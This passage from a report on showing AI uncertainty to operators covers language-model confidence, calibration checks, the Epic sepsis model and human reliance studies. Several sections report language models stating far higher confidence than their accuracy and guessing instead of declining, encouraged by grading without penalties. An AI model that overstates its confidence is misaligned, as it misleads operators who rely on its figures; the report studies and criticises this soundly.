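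**Stated confidence.** The simplest method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number. This was the weakest of the three methods in the small models above, but it looks better in models trained to reason at length before answering. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested three such models on 17 tasks. They also took an equally weighted average of stated confidence and agreement.

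| AUC | Mathematics | Other science and technical subjects | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, 1 answer | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence, 8 answers | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement, 8 answers | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Both combined, 2 answers | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |

Using both signals with two answers worked better than using either signal alone with eight. This greatly reduces computation, because a reasoning model must produce another long chain of reasoning for every extra answer. Generating two answers would still be too slow for many decisions an operator must make in seconds.

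A high AUC doesn't mean that the probabilities are calibrated. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to pick open mathematical conjectures that it had at least a 50% chance of resolving. It gave itself an average chance of 62% but solved only 9 of 87 (10%). Its estimates still had an AUC of 0.714. It solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave at least a 75% chance, and 5 of the other 70. The estimates were far too high, but they were useful for choosing which problems to try first.

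The gap can be smaller on other tasks. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time, while Anthropic's Fable 5 was better calibrated. Almost all of GPT-5.6-sol's figures were above 90%, which leaves little range for distinguishing good answers from bad.

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and measured the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Five models did worse than the 0.1875 they would have got by guessing at random and stating 25% each time.

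A model's stated confidence can be higher when it is wrong. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models had to work out an author's age from the writing. For five of them, stated confidence was unrelated to correctness or tended to be higher on wrong answers. The task is narrow and odd, but the result suggests that good results on general questions may not carry over to a particular control room or clinic.

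**Agreement among different models.** A second model may not repeat mistakes that the first makes consistently. In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) treat variation among one model's answers as aleatoric uncertainty and the extra disagreement between models as epistemic. They took two answers from each of five small models instead of ten from one. Adding the disagreement between models raised the average AUC on all ten tasks. It also raised the AUC on short factual questions from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though 0.58 is not much better than guessing.

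This works best when there is one right answer, because two good summaries of a patient's history can differ a lot without either being wrong. Models from different companies also make some of the same mistakes. Ding found that the two smaller Claude models he tested chose the same wrong answers as the GPT models more often than chance would predict.

### A system for hydrogen leaks

Few of these tests involved a tool built for operators. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, by Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, presents such a tool, designed for a control room that oversees the transfer of compressed hydrogen to a ship. Hydrogen can burn once it reaches 4% of the air, and a conventional emergency shutdown stops the transfer if the sensors detect that level. The AI system is meant to warn operators early enough to avoid a shutdown, which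 it does not control. It takes seconds to run, whereas a detailed physical simulation would take hours.

It works in two stages:

1. When any of 29 sensors reads above 0.9% hydrogen, an ensemble of seven small networks starts estimating the leak rate. After 10 seconds, the system fixes the estimate at the networks' average. If they disagree widely, it can flag the estimate as unreliable.
2. A Gaussian process takes the leak rate, the time and a position, and predicts the hydrogen concentration there. The operator sees a map of predicted concentrations and a second map of their uncertainty.

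The researchers used data from 22 experiments and 10 simulations of leaks in a channel 5.8 metres long. The estimated leak rate was off by 0.052 grams per second on average for leaks of up to 1.27 grams per second. But the networks severely underestimated leaks above 1 gram per second, which were rare in the training data. This is a serious weakness because the second stage then predicts too little hydrogen for the most dangerous leaks.

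The Gaussian process was off by an average of 1.8 percentage points of hydrogen when given the true leak rate, and 2.5 points when given the estimated rate. The researchers consider the larger error acceptable, but it is more than half of the 4% limit that operators care about.

How the model described noise made a large difference to its uncertainty estimates. With the usual bell curve, the 95% intervals often missed the true concentration for large leaks. A beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1 as a concentration must, gave wider and safer intervals. In four test experiments, again using the true leak rate, they did better than their stated coverage:

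| Stated coverage | Actual coverage | Average width, in percentage points of hydrogen |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88.3% | 4.4 |
| 68% | 94.9% | 6.5 |
| 95% | 99.0% | 12.8 |

The researchers argue that intervals that are too wide are safer than intervals that are too narrow. That is reasonable, but an interval 12.8 points wide will often include both safe and flammable concentrations, so it may not help an operator decide. The intervals labelled 68% were half as wide and still contained about 95% of the readings, which suggests that recalibration could make the display considerably more useful.

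When uncertainty is high, they advise operators to trigger preventive barriers such as slowing the transfer, ventilating the space and turning on water sprinklers. This fits the cost rule for taking precautions, since slowing a transfer costs far less than an explosion. They also want operators to help develop the system or be trained to read its uncertainty. Otherwise, they suggest an extra layer that flags unreliable predictions. No operators have tried it yet.

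### Adding the operator's own list

The hydrogen system makes its prediction without input from the operator. In Noorani and colleagues' method, a doctor first writes a short list of possible diagnoses, and the algorithm then removes unlikely ones and adds any the doctor may have missed.

It uses two thresholds, one for diagnoses on the doctor's list and another for the rest. In practice, the doctor's own candidates usually get the more lenient one. To set the thresholds, the developer divides past cases by whether the doctor's list contained the right answer, then applies the conformal method to each group separately. If new cases are exchangeable with the old ones, this gives two guarantees:

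- if the right answer is on the person's list, the final list keeps it with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%;
- if the person missed it, the final list adds it with at least another chosen probability, such as 70%.

The researchers used those settings to test the method on people's labels for very noisy photographs. The two most popular labels included the right one 80% of the time. The expected coverage of the combined lists is therefore 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.90, and the measured coverage was 90%. The combined lists averaged 1.49 labels, down from two, while lists from the AI alone averaged 1.65 for about the same coverage.

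They also tried it on synthetic patient records, where a rule-based program stood in for the doctor. The program's first choice was right 71% of the time. Combining the program with GPT-5 raised coverage to 91%, with an average of 1.59 diagnoses per list. With the weaker GPT-4o, coverage was 90%, but the lists averaged 2.84 diagnoses.

The second guarantee needs a lot of data if the person rarely misses the right answer. If a doctor's lists miss the right diagnosis in only 5% of cases, collecting 99 misses takes about 2,000 cases. People may also change how they write their lists once they know that an AI will edit them, which would break exchangeability. Noorani and colleagues offer a second version that adjusts the thresholds after each case and needs no assumption about the data. But it needs the right answer after every case, which many operations never provide. Both versions guarantee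 only what is on the list. Finding out whether people then choose the right item from it requires trials with people.

### Matching methods to situations

The comparisons above come from different tasks, so these pairings are starting points for a designer to test.

| Situation | Where to start | Computing per recommendation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast alarm | Output probability with temperature scaling, plus a single-pass check for unfamiliar inputs | About one pass | The check can miss a strange input whose features look familiar |
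| Forecast of a quantity | Gaussian process for a few inputs or an ensemble for many, with a conformal adjustment to the interval | One pass, or about five for an ensemble | The interval may be too wide to settle the decision |
| Image reading | Ensemble of about five networks with temperature scaling; a conformal list if several diagnoses are plausible | About five passes | Networks trained on the same images can share mistakes |
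| Written advice | Stated confidence combined with agreement between two answers; a different model as well if there is one right answer | Two or more full answers | Models can agree on a wrong answer, and stated figures are often too high |

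## Checking whether the confidence figures are calibrated

A designer who can produce confidence figures should check them against past cases where the right answer is known. The basic method is a reliability table, which groups recommendations by stated confidence and shows how often each group was right. For example, a table for an air traffic tool might cover 1,000 of its past recommendations.

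| Stated confidence | Recommendations | Right | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 600 | 510 | 85% | 5 points |
| 60% | 400 | 200 | 50% | 10 points |

The tool is overconfident in both rows. The expected calibration error reduces the table to one number by averaging the gaps, with each row weighted by its share of the cases:

(600/1,000) × 0.05 + (400/1,000) × 0.10 = 0.07.

The figures are therefore off by 7 percentage points on average. Real systems show many different figures, such as 87% or 91%, so the designer has to group them into ranges, and the choice of ranges affects the result. Figures that are too high can cancel out figures that are too low in a wide range, and a narrow range may contain so few cases that chance alone creates a gap. With 20 cases in each range and figures near 50%, even a perfectly calibrated system would show an average gap of about 9 points.

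The easiest fix is to relabel the figures, showing 85% instead of 90% and 50% instead of 60%, and then check the new labels on fresh cases. But a calibration error of zero doesn't make the figures useful. The tool was right in 710 of the 1,000 cases, so showing 71% beside every recommendation would be calibrated, yet it wouldn't help operators tell which recommendations are more likely to be wrong.

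The Brier score, which averages the squared gaps between stated probabilities and outcomes, does register the difference (lower is better).

| Figures shown | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60%, as stated | 0.07 | 0.182 |
| 85% and 50%, after relabelling | 0 | 0.177 |
| 71% every time | 0 | 0.206 |

The original figures are miscalibrated, yet they score better than the constant one. The reason is that the Brier score has three parts:

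Brier score = calibration penalty − credit for separating cases + a(1 − a),

where a is the overall accuracy, here 0.71. The calibration penalty is the weighted average of the squared gaps in the reliability table. The credit is the weighted average of the squared distances between each row's observed frequency and the overall accuracy. For the original figures, this gives 0.0055 − 0.0294 + 0.2059 = 0.182. The credit is more than five times the penalty. Relabelling can remove the penalty but can't add to the credit, so a designer with plenty of past cases should usually prefer a method that separates good advice from bad, even if its raw figures are badly off.

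### A dangerous group inside a good average

Now suppose that the 600 recommendations marked 90% came from two kinds of weather.

| Weather | Recommendations marked 90% | Right | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 500 | 470 | 94% |
| Storm | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Both | 600 | 510 | 85% |

In routine weather, the confidence figure is slightly too low. In storms, it is 50 points too high, and most of the advice is wrong. If a wrong turn counts as a loss of 20 and a check as a loss of 5, a controller who trusts the 90% figure in a storm loses 12 per case on average, compared with 5 for checking. Relabelling makes little difference in storms. The tool would show 85% in all weather, which would reduce the overall calibration error to zero but leave the storm figure 45 points too high.

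The summary number can also hide poor calibration in rare conditions. If only 10 of the 1,000 recommendations came from storms, a gap of 50 percentage points would add just 0.005 to the calibration error. The formula also treats confidence figures that are too low and too high the same, although overconfident advice is usually more dangerous. So the designer should keep the table, with the direction of each gap, and make a separate one for every condition in which the system could plausibly do worse.

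Operators are probably the best people to suggest those conditions, since they know about the old scanner, the night shift or the aircraft type that always climbs slowly. Nobody can test every combination, because even ten yes-or-no conditions define 1,024 groups, most of them with very few cases. Once the designer finds a poorly calibrated group, they can give the model the missing information (here, the weather), calibrate the group separately, or stop showing a confidence figure for it.

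### How many cases a check needs

With 510 right out of 600, the 85% figure has a margin of error of about 3 points, which is small enough to conclude that 90% is too high. With 40 right out of 100 storm cases, the margin is about 10 points, which is still easily small enough. But if only 4 out of 10 storm cases had been right, the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 12% to 74%.

High confidence figures need far more evidence to check. Suppose a system makes no errors in 300 cases marked 99%. If its true error rate were e, the chance of seeing no errors would be (1 − e)^300, which falls to 5% when e is about 0.01. So the 300 cases only show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, when there are no errors, this upper limit is 3 divided by the number of cases.

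| Figure to support | Cases needed with no errors |
|---|---|
| 99% | about 300 |
| 99.9% | about 3,000 |
| 99.99% | about 30,000 |

A single error in the 300 cases raises the upper limit to about 1.6%. These calculations also assume that the cases are independent. A hundred recommendations from three storms are much weaker evidence than a hundred from different storms, because the same unusual wind may have caused most of the errors.

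Simulation can supply more cases, but only for situations its builders thought of. If the data are insufficient to distinguish 99% from 99.9%, the system should show a less precise figure that the data support, such as "above 95%".

### When conditions change

A check on past cases applies only to future cases that resemble them. A change in the weather can worsen the air traffic tool's calibration even if the tool stays the same. Storms made up one-sixth of the cases marked 90%. In a season when they make up half, the share of right answers drops from 85% to 67%.

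The coverage of a conformal list or interval can have the same problem. A method with 90% coverage overall might have 95% in routine weather and 65% in storms. If storms come to make up half the cases, overall coverage falls to 80%. The guarantee no longer applies, because the new cases are not exchangeable with the old ones. The drop may not be visible on the display, because the lists can look the same as before.

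A change in how common a problem is can harm calibration just as much. Suppose a model is calibrated at a hospital where 7% of patients have a certain disease, and a second hospital, where 2% have it, starts using the model. Even if patients with the disease look the same at both hospitals, and so do patients without it, a stated risk of 30% at the second hospital corresponds to a true risk of about 10%. By Bayes' rule, a patient's odds of having the disease fall by the same factor as the odds in the population.

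New equipment or procedures can also change what the inputs mean, and reweighting old cases won't correct for that. Reweighting won't help with conditions that are rare in the old cases either, such as the large leaks that the hydrogen system underestimated.

Engineers call these changes drift, and *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) reviews ways to detect and correct it in medicine. Changes in the inputs are the easiest to spot, because the inputs are available immediately while the right answers may take weeks. But these changes don't show how far off the confidence figures now are, so somebody has to collect outcomes again to measure that.

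### A sepsis warning used in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 the electronic health records company Epic Systems released a model that warns of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations and found that it was poorly calibrated and missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. Its AUC was 0.63, where 0.5 is guessing, substantially worse than Epic had reported. Epic disputed the study, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

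Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can tune it to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it through 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems. All four had tuned the model before use, and it did better than the first version at every site. By August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

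The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. To compare the sites, Wong and colleagues looked for the score at which alerts would catch 60% of the patients who later developed sepsis.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
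| Patients above that score who develop sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Catching 60% of cases with Epic's score takes a threshold of 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory, in Georgia. Epic suggests starting with a threshold of 25, which would catch less than 60% in Michigan and more than 60% at Emory. A doctor who moved between the two would have to relearn what the scores mean.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* that the score isn't a percentage, though it looks like one. A hospital that wants to show a probability has to use data from its own patients to work out the probability that corresponds to each score. That probability can vary with age, even within one hospital group. Tuttle and colleagues studied 31,951 hospitalisations at three Boston-area hospitals, using the version of the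 model without local tuning. Among patients who scored at least 25, 22.9% of those under 34 developed sepsis, compared with 13.7% of those over 69. The AUC was 0.87 in the younger group and 0.75 in the older one. Only 54 patients under 34 had sepsis, so the figures for that group are rough.

Tuttle and colleagues also found that the model's apparent quality depends heavily on what counts as one prediction. Most studies take one score per patient. For patients who developed sepsis, Tuttle and colleagues took the highest score in the eight hours before it began, and for everyone else the highest score of the whole stay. This gave an AUC of 0.86, and 14.5% of flagged patients developed sepsis. But the method uses hindsight, because nobody on the ward knows in advance when sepsis will begin.

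Tuttle and colleagues then repeated the analysis from the clinician's position. At each hour, they took the highest score of the past two hours and asked whether sepsis began in the next eight. The AUC fell to 0.62, and only 4% of alerts were followed by sepsis, or 24 false alerts for every true one. Wong and colleagues also analysed individual predictions but got much higher AUCs, 0.75 to 0.85, over a 12-hour window. Local tuning may account for part of the difference. Tuttle and colleagues also averaged results hour by hour, so their results were not improved simply because most sepsis begins soon after admission.

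The 14.5% and the 4% measure different things, so a display that says only "risk of sepsis" would leave the clinician to guess which one is meant. The display has to give the time window with the figure.

With so many false alerts, hospitals are tempted to mute the warning for some hours after it fires. Wong and colleagues recommend this, but note that it can't make the alerts more accurate. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUC fell to 0.53, hardly better than chance. They think this was probably because early false alarms silenced later alerts that would have come just before sepsis began. A hospital that mutes alerts should therefore test the system with muting on, since that is how its staff will use it.

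The second version can't make reliable predictions in the first hour without a blood count. For this reason, between 9.8% and 30.1% of sepsis cases at the four health systems never got a usable score, and the accuracy results exclude them.

### When operators act on the warnings

Once a system is in use, its figures can look wrong because staff act on them and prevent some of the predicted harm. Suppose 100 patients each have a 40% risk of getting worse if untreated, and the system correctly shows 40% for each. Staff treat 80 of them, and treatment halves the risk. Then 16 of the treated patients and 8 of the 20 untreated patients get worse, or 24 of the 100. A reliability table would compare this 24% with the stated 40%, making the model look far too pessimistic even though it gave the correct risk without treatment for every patient.

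Relabelling 40% as 24% could then harm patients. If staff treat patients only when the risk is above 30%, they would stop treating this group, and 40 patients would get worse instead of 24. Air traffic control has the same problem. A tool warns of a conflict, the controller turns one of the aircraft and the two pass safely, so the record shows a warning and no conflict.

Warnings can also make a model look better than it is. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if the patient showed signs of organ failure and clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to place those orders, which then count as part of the evidence that the alert was right. To check for this, they compared sepsis rates before and after the new model was introduced and found no significant difference. All four sites had already been using alerts from the old version,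 so staff behaviour probably changed less than it would have with a first installation. They say the general problem has no standard solution.

The cleanest remedy is to run the system silently, making predictions that nobody sees. Tuttle and colleagues had data from such a period, so the alerts could not have influenced treatment. Doctors still treated patients on their own judgement, and a silent run can't remove the effect of that treatment. A silent run also covers only the period before launch, and the figures may drift later. Once staff depend on the display, it is hard to switch it off for a new check. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions silently but couldn't, because the hospitals needed the alerts for patient care.

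Another method is to check only the cases that nobody acted on. In the example, 8 of the 20 untreated patients got worse, which gives the correct 40%. This works only if the untreated patients resemble the rest, and they seldom will. Staff leave patients untreated because those patients look less ill, often for reasons not in the record. If the untreated group had a true risk of 20%, 4 of the 20 would get worse, and the model would look even more poorly calibrated.

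An analyst who knows how well the treatment works can add back the events it prevented. Treatment halves the risk here, so dividing the 16 events among treated patients by 0.5 gives 32, and adding the 8 events among untreated patients gives the correct total of 40. The result depends on the assumed effect. If the analyst thought treatment removed only a quarter of the risk, the total would come to about 29.

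Withholding a small, random share of warnings gives a fair comparison without any such assumption. Measuring a 40% risk to within 10 points would take about 90 withheld warnings. Withholding sepsis warnings is hard to defend. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research linking each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. Withholding a warning about two aircraft on converging paths would be unacceptable. Analysts can instead replay the recorded traffic in a simulator, leaving out the turn the controller ordered, and see how close the aircraft would have come. The result depends on the simulator's model of winds and climb rates, which may have the same errors as the tool.

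All of these methods take planning, which few developers seem to do. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* cites a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after launch.

### Language models

Overconfidence in language models is often large enough to see without a full reliability table, because the calibration error is always at least the gap between average confidence and overall accuracy. By this measure, the error was at least 0.52 for ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra's estimates of its chances on open mathematical conjectures, and at least 0.16 for GPT-5.6-sol's answers. Relabelling GPT-5.6-sol's confidence figures could correct their average, but they were so tightly bunched that the operator would see nearly the same figure for every answer.

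The way developers test models may be part of the cause. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, argues that grading right answers without a penalty for wrong ones rewards models for attempting every question. Even a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Grading by Brier score, where lower is better, would remove this incentive. If the true chance of being right is q, stating a confidence of p gives an expected score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest when p equals q.

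The company's own test, AA-Omniscience, asks factual questions in fields such as health, law and engineering, and lets the model decline to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted).

The rate is the share of questions a model answered wrongly, out of all those it did not answer correctly. The rates below for the two GPT-6.2 models come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), and the others come from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026).

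| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, maximum effort | 55% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

These rates measure abstention, not calibration. A model that attempts every question, states 60% confidence each time and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its hallucination rate is 100%. A second model might decline 50 of 100 questions and answer the other 50 with a stated confidence of 99%, getting 45 right and 5 wrong. Its hallucination rate would be only 9%, but its confidence figures would be 9 points too high.

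A model doesn't need much knowledge to have a low rate either. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the test, at 8%. The rate can also vary with the effort setting. Gemini 4 Carbon's is 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort.

The rates can also change a lot between releases. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that on an earlier version of the test, the rate fell from 92% for GPT-6 Astra's predecessor to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. An operator may well prefer a system that sometimes gives no recommendation to one that guesses. But a hospital or control centre that wants to show a confidence figure still has to build a reliability table for the exact model and setting it uses, and rebuild it whenever the supplier changes the model.

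### What miscalibrated figures do to people

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 members of the public 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered alone, then saw a simulated AI's answer with a label of high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own. The AI was right on 10 of the 20. In a pilot study, people working alone had answered correctly about 26% of the time.

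The researchers called a label calibrated if it showed high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one, and miscalibrated if it did the reverse. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after advice with calibrated labels and by 2 points after advice with miscalibrated ones.

Overconfident labels did harm by making people considerably more likely to give up a right answer. Among people who were right at first and then saw wrong advice, the odds of switching to a wrong answer divided by the odds of staying right were 0.14 when the advice carried a low confidence label and 0.46 when it carried a high one. Most people still kept their right answer, even when the label was high.

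Underconfident labels had a larger effect. For people who were wrong at first and then saw correct advice, the researchers divided the odds of staying wrong by the odds of correcting the answer. The ratio was 0.54 when the advice carried a high-confidence label, so more people corrected their answer than kept it. With a low-confidence label the ratio was 6.29, and most people rejected the advice.

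The gap between 20 points and 2 exaggerates what better calibration could achieve in practice. Calibration is a property of a long series of confidence figures, so a single label can't be calibrated. In this experiment, the "calibrated" labels in effect revealed whether each answer was right, which no real system can do. The comparison therefore mixes calibration with the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. All participants also saw the same puzzles in the same order, so some of the difference may come from the puzzles.

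Participants rated advice with calibrated labels as slightly more useful (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale), though nobody had told them which labels to trust. The marked confidence level affected ratings more. Advice marked high was rated 2.48, and advice marked low was rated 1.87. Asking operators whether they find the figures useful may therefore mostly show that they like confident advice.

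One argument for deliberately overstating an AI's confidence is that people often give its advice too little weight. Fregosi and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou in which making an AI look more confident than it was sometimes improved people's accuracy. This is risky because people differ in how much they discount the figure. The radiologists who gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its proper weight would have needed to see about 99.98% to respond as they should to 90%, but a colleague who took 99.98% at face value would stop checking altogether.

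*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) kept the AI's accuracy fixed and varied only its confidence figures, which makes for a cleaner test. Online participants looked at photos and decided whether each showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. People working alone were right 65.1% of the time, and the AI was right 70% of the time. The AI's stated confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group, and individual figures were within 15 points of that average. Each group had 42 people, who did 10 practice tasks and then 30 that counted.

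In a second experiment with 126 new people, Li and colleagues also told participants during the practice round whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, showed them the right answer after each task, and reported the overall accuracy at the end. The overreliance and underreliance rates below are the study's own measures and are most useful for comparing the groups.

| | AI states 60% | AI states 70% | AI states 80% |
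|---|---|---|---|
| **Not told** | | | |
| Gain in accuracy, in points | 6.5 | 11.9 | 7.2 |
| Overreliance | 29.6% | 28.2% | 41.3% |
| Underreliance | 83.3% | 73.0% | 73.2% |
| **Told, with feedback** | | | |
| Gain in accuracy, in points | 7.0 | 12.5 | 8.0 |
| Overreliance | 32.1% | 29.1% | 31.6% |
| Underreliance | 80.3% | 72.7% | 80.4% |

Confidence figures that were 10 points too high or too low removed about 40% of the benefit of the AI's advice. Without help, only 29% of people with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident one recognised the problem, and most of the others thought the figures were about right.

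After the warning and feedback, about three-quarters of each group recognised the miscalibration, but their decisions hardly improved. With the overconfident AI, people followed wrong advice less often but also rejected right advice more often, and the small rise in accuracy, from 7.2 to 8.0 points, could easily have been due to chance. With the underconfident AI, no measure of reliance or accuracy changed significantly. Both groups also came to trust the AI's answers less, although the answers were exactly as accurate as before.

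The way participants learned of the problem may partly explain this. The message about the overconfident AI gave the example of a system that states 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one. The message about the underconfident AI also doubled the gap. The practice round couldn't correct this exaggeration, because 7 right answers out of 10 are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 35% to 93%. Participants received the message and the feedback together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

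A developer who knows that the figures run 10 points high can lower them by 10 points instead of warning operators, and in this experiment the people who saw correct figures gained the most, with or without the extra help. The experiment used city photos, however, and trained operators in a control room may react differently.

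## Choosing how to show uncertainty

A designer with calibrated figures still has to decide how to show them to operators. If an advised turn is 90% likely to keep two aircraft apart, the display could show "90%", "9 out of 10 turns like this keep the aircraft apart", the words "highly confident" or a green light. An alarm could sound more urgent when a conflict is more likely. A diagnostic system could show a prediction set, a list of possible diagnoses that gets longer when uncertainty is higher.

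Some of these formats keep more information than others. A percentage shows the difference between 76% and 89%, while a traffic light may be green for both. The lost detail matters only if the operator should act differently at the two levels, for example by checking the recommendation at 76% but not at 89%.

### Percentages and frequencies

A percentage is compact and precise, but many people misread probabilities. In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, Cao, Liu and Huang (2024) cite research in which patients, journalists and doctors struggled to interpret health statistics. Cao et al. tested the common remedy of giving counts instead of percentages.

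The study's 50 participants, none trained in skin cancer diagnosis, judged whether 15 photographed skin lesions were cancer. They answered alone, then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. The AI was right on 12 of the 15. Each participant saw its answers presented in one of four ways.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Did people switch to the AI's answer more often when it was more confident? | Switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one |
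|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | 8 of 18 |
| Raw percentage | No | 12 of 24 |
| Calibrated percentage | No | 14 of 23 |
| Calibrated count | Yes | 12 of 21 |

Only the people who saw counts responded to the AI's confidence, but they were no better at resisting its wrong answers and didn't rate the counts as easier to understand. Counts may have prevented overconfidence when a participant and the AI agreed on a wrong answer. In those cases, people who saw no figure became 13 points more confident on a 100-point scale, while those who saw counts became 2.5 points less confident.

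This is weak evidence for counts. Each group had only about a dozen people, and the main analysis treated every disagreement with the AI as a separate observation, although many came from the same person.

The message was also worded oddly. For an answer with 72% confidence, it said that the AI would call 72 of 100 similar samples benign, and that 51 of those 72 would actually be benign. Cao and colleagues got the second number by multiplying the confidence by itself. A plainer message would say that 72 of 100 answers like this one are right. At 90% confidence, their method gives 90 and 81. The second number therefore drops by 30 when confidence drops 18 points, from 90% to 72%, and people may have reacted to that larger drop rather than to the use of counts.

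Counts can also show how much evidence there is, a possible advantage that this experiment didn't test. "9 of 10 such cases" and "900 of 1,000 such cases" both mean 90%, but the first is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%, and the second only with about 88% to 92%. This works only if the designer shows the real number of past cases instead of scaling it to 10 or 100. The designer also has to define "such cases". For the air traffic tool that did badly in storms, the count would be "85 of 100" for all turns marked 90%, but "40 of 100" for those in storms.

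### Confidence in words

Verbal labels such as "likely" are easy to read, but people can disagree about what they mean. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) avoided this problem in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* by telling participants that "highly confident" meant 90% and "somewhat confident" meant 60%.

The 131 participants, all undergraduates, each completed 200 simulated missions. In each mission, they had up to 25 seconds to choose which of two uninhabited vehicles to send. The better choice depended on travel time, fuel use, how easily others could detect the vehicle, and conditions such as rain along the route. An automated adviser recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. After every mission, participants learned whether the adviser and their own choice had been right.

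The adviser's recommendations were labeled "highly confident" or "somewhat confident" for 67 participants and had no label for the other 64. The two labels were about equally common, so in 100 missions about 45 "highly confident" recommendations were right and 5 were wrong, while about 30 "somewhat confident" ones were right and 20 were wrong.

Each participant did half of the missions with a basic display and half with a more transparent one. The basic display showed how much weight the adviser gave to each criterion. The more transparent one also showed which vehicle the adviser rated best on each criterion, how it had adjusted the scores for the conditions, and what outcome it predicted. Careful participants could use this extra information to spot the adviser's mistakes, such as a missing rain symbol or a wrong adjustment. Some correct recommendations also contained harmless mistakes,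 so rejecting every recommendation with an error was not a reliable strategy.

| | "Somewhat" compared with "highly" | Labels compared with no labels | More transparency compared with less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | Lower | No clear difference | Higher |
| Correct rejection rate | Higher | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Telling right advice from wrong | No clear difference | No clear difference | Better |
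| Time for correct decisions | Longer | No clear difference | Shorter |
| Reported workload | Higher | No clear difference | Lower |

People used the labels. When the adviser was only somewhat confident, they rejected more of its advice, both right and wrong. But they became no better at telling the two apart, and overall they did no better than people without labels.

The fuller display helped people recognise right advice, but they accepted as much wrong advice as before, even though the mistakes were visible on the screen. Tatasciore and colleagues had hoped that a low-confidence label would prompt people to study the details when a mistake was most likely. They found no sign of this. If anything, the fuller display raised hit rates slightly less among people who had labels (by 0.57 standard deviations, against 0.70 among people without them), a difference of borderline statistical significance.

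Even perfect use of these labels could not have helped much. Both labels meant that the advice was more likely right than wrong, so people could use them only to decide how strong their own evidence should be before they overruled the adviser. Suppose a participant's own assessment has a sensitivity (d′) of 1.5, meaning that right advice typically looks 1.5 standard deviations better than wrong advice. Under the standard signal detection model, the best possible use of the labels would raise the share of correct decisions from 82.5% to 84.7%. An experiment of this size could miss a gain that small.

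### Pilots and icing

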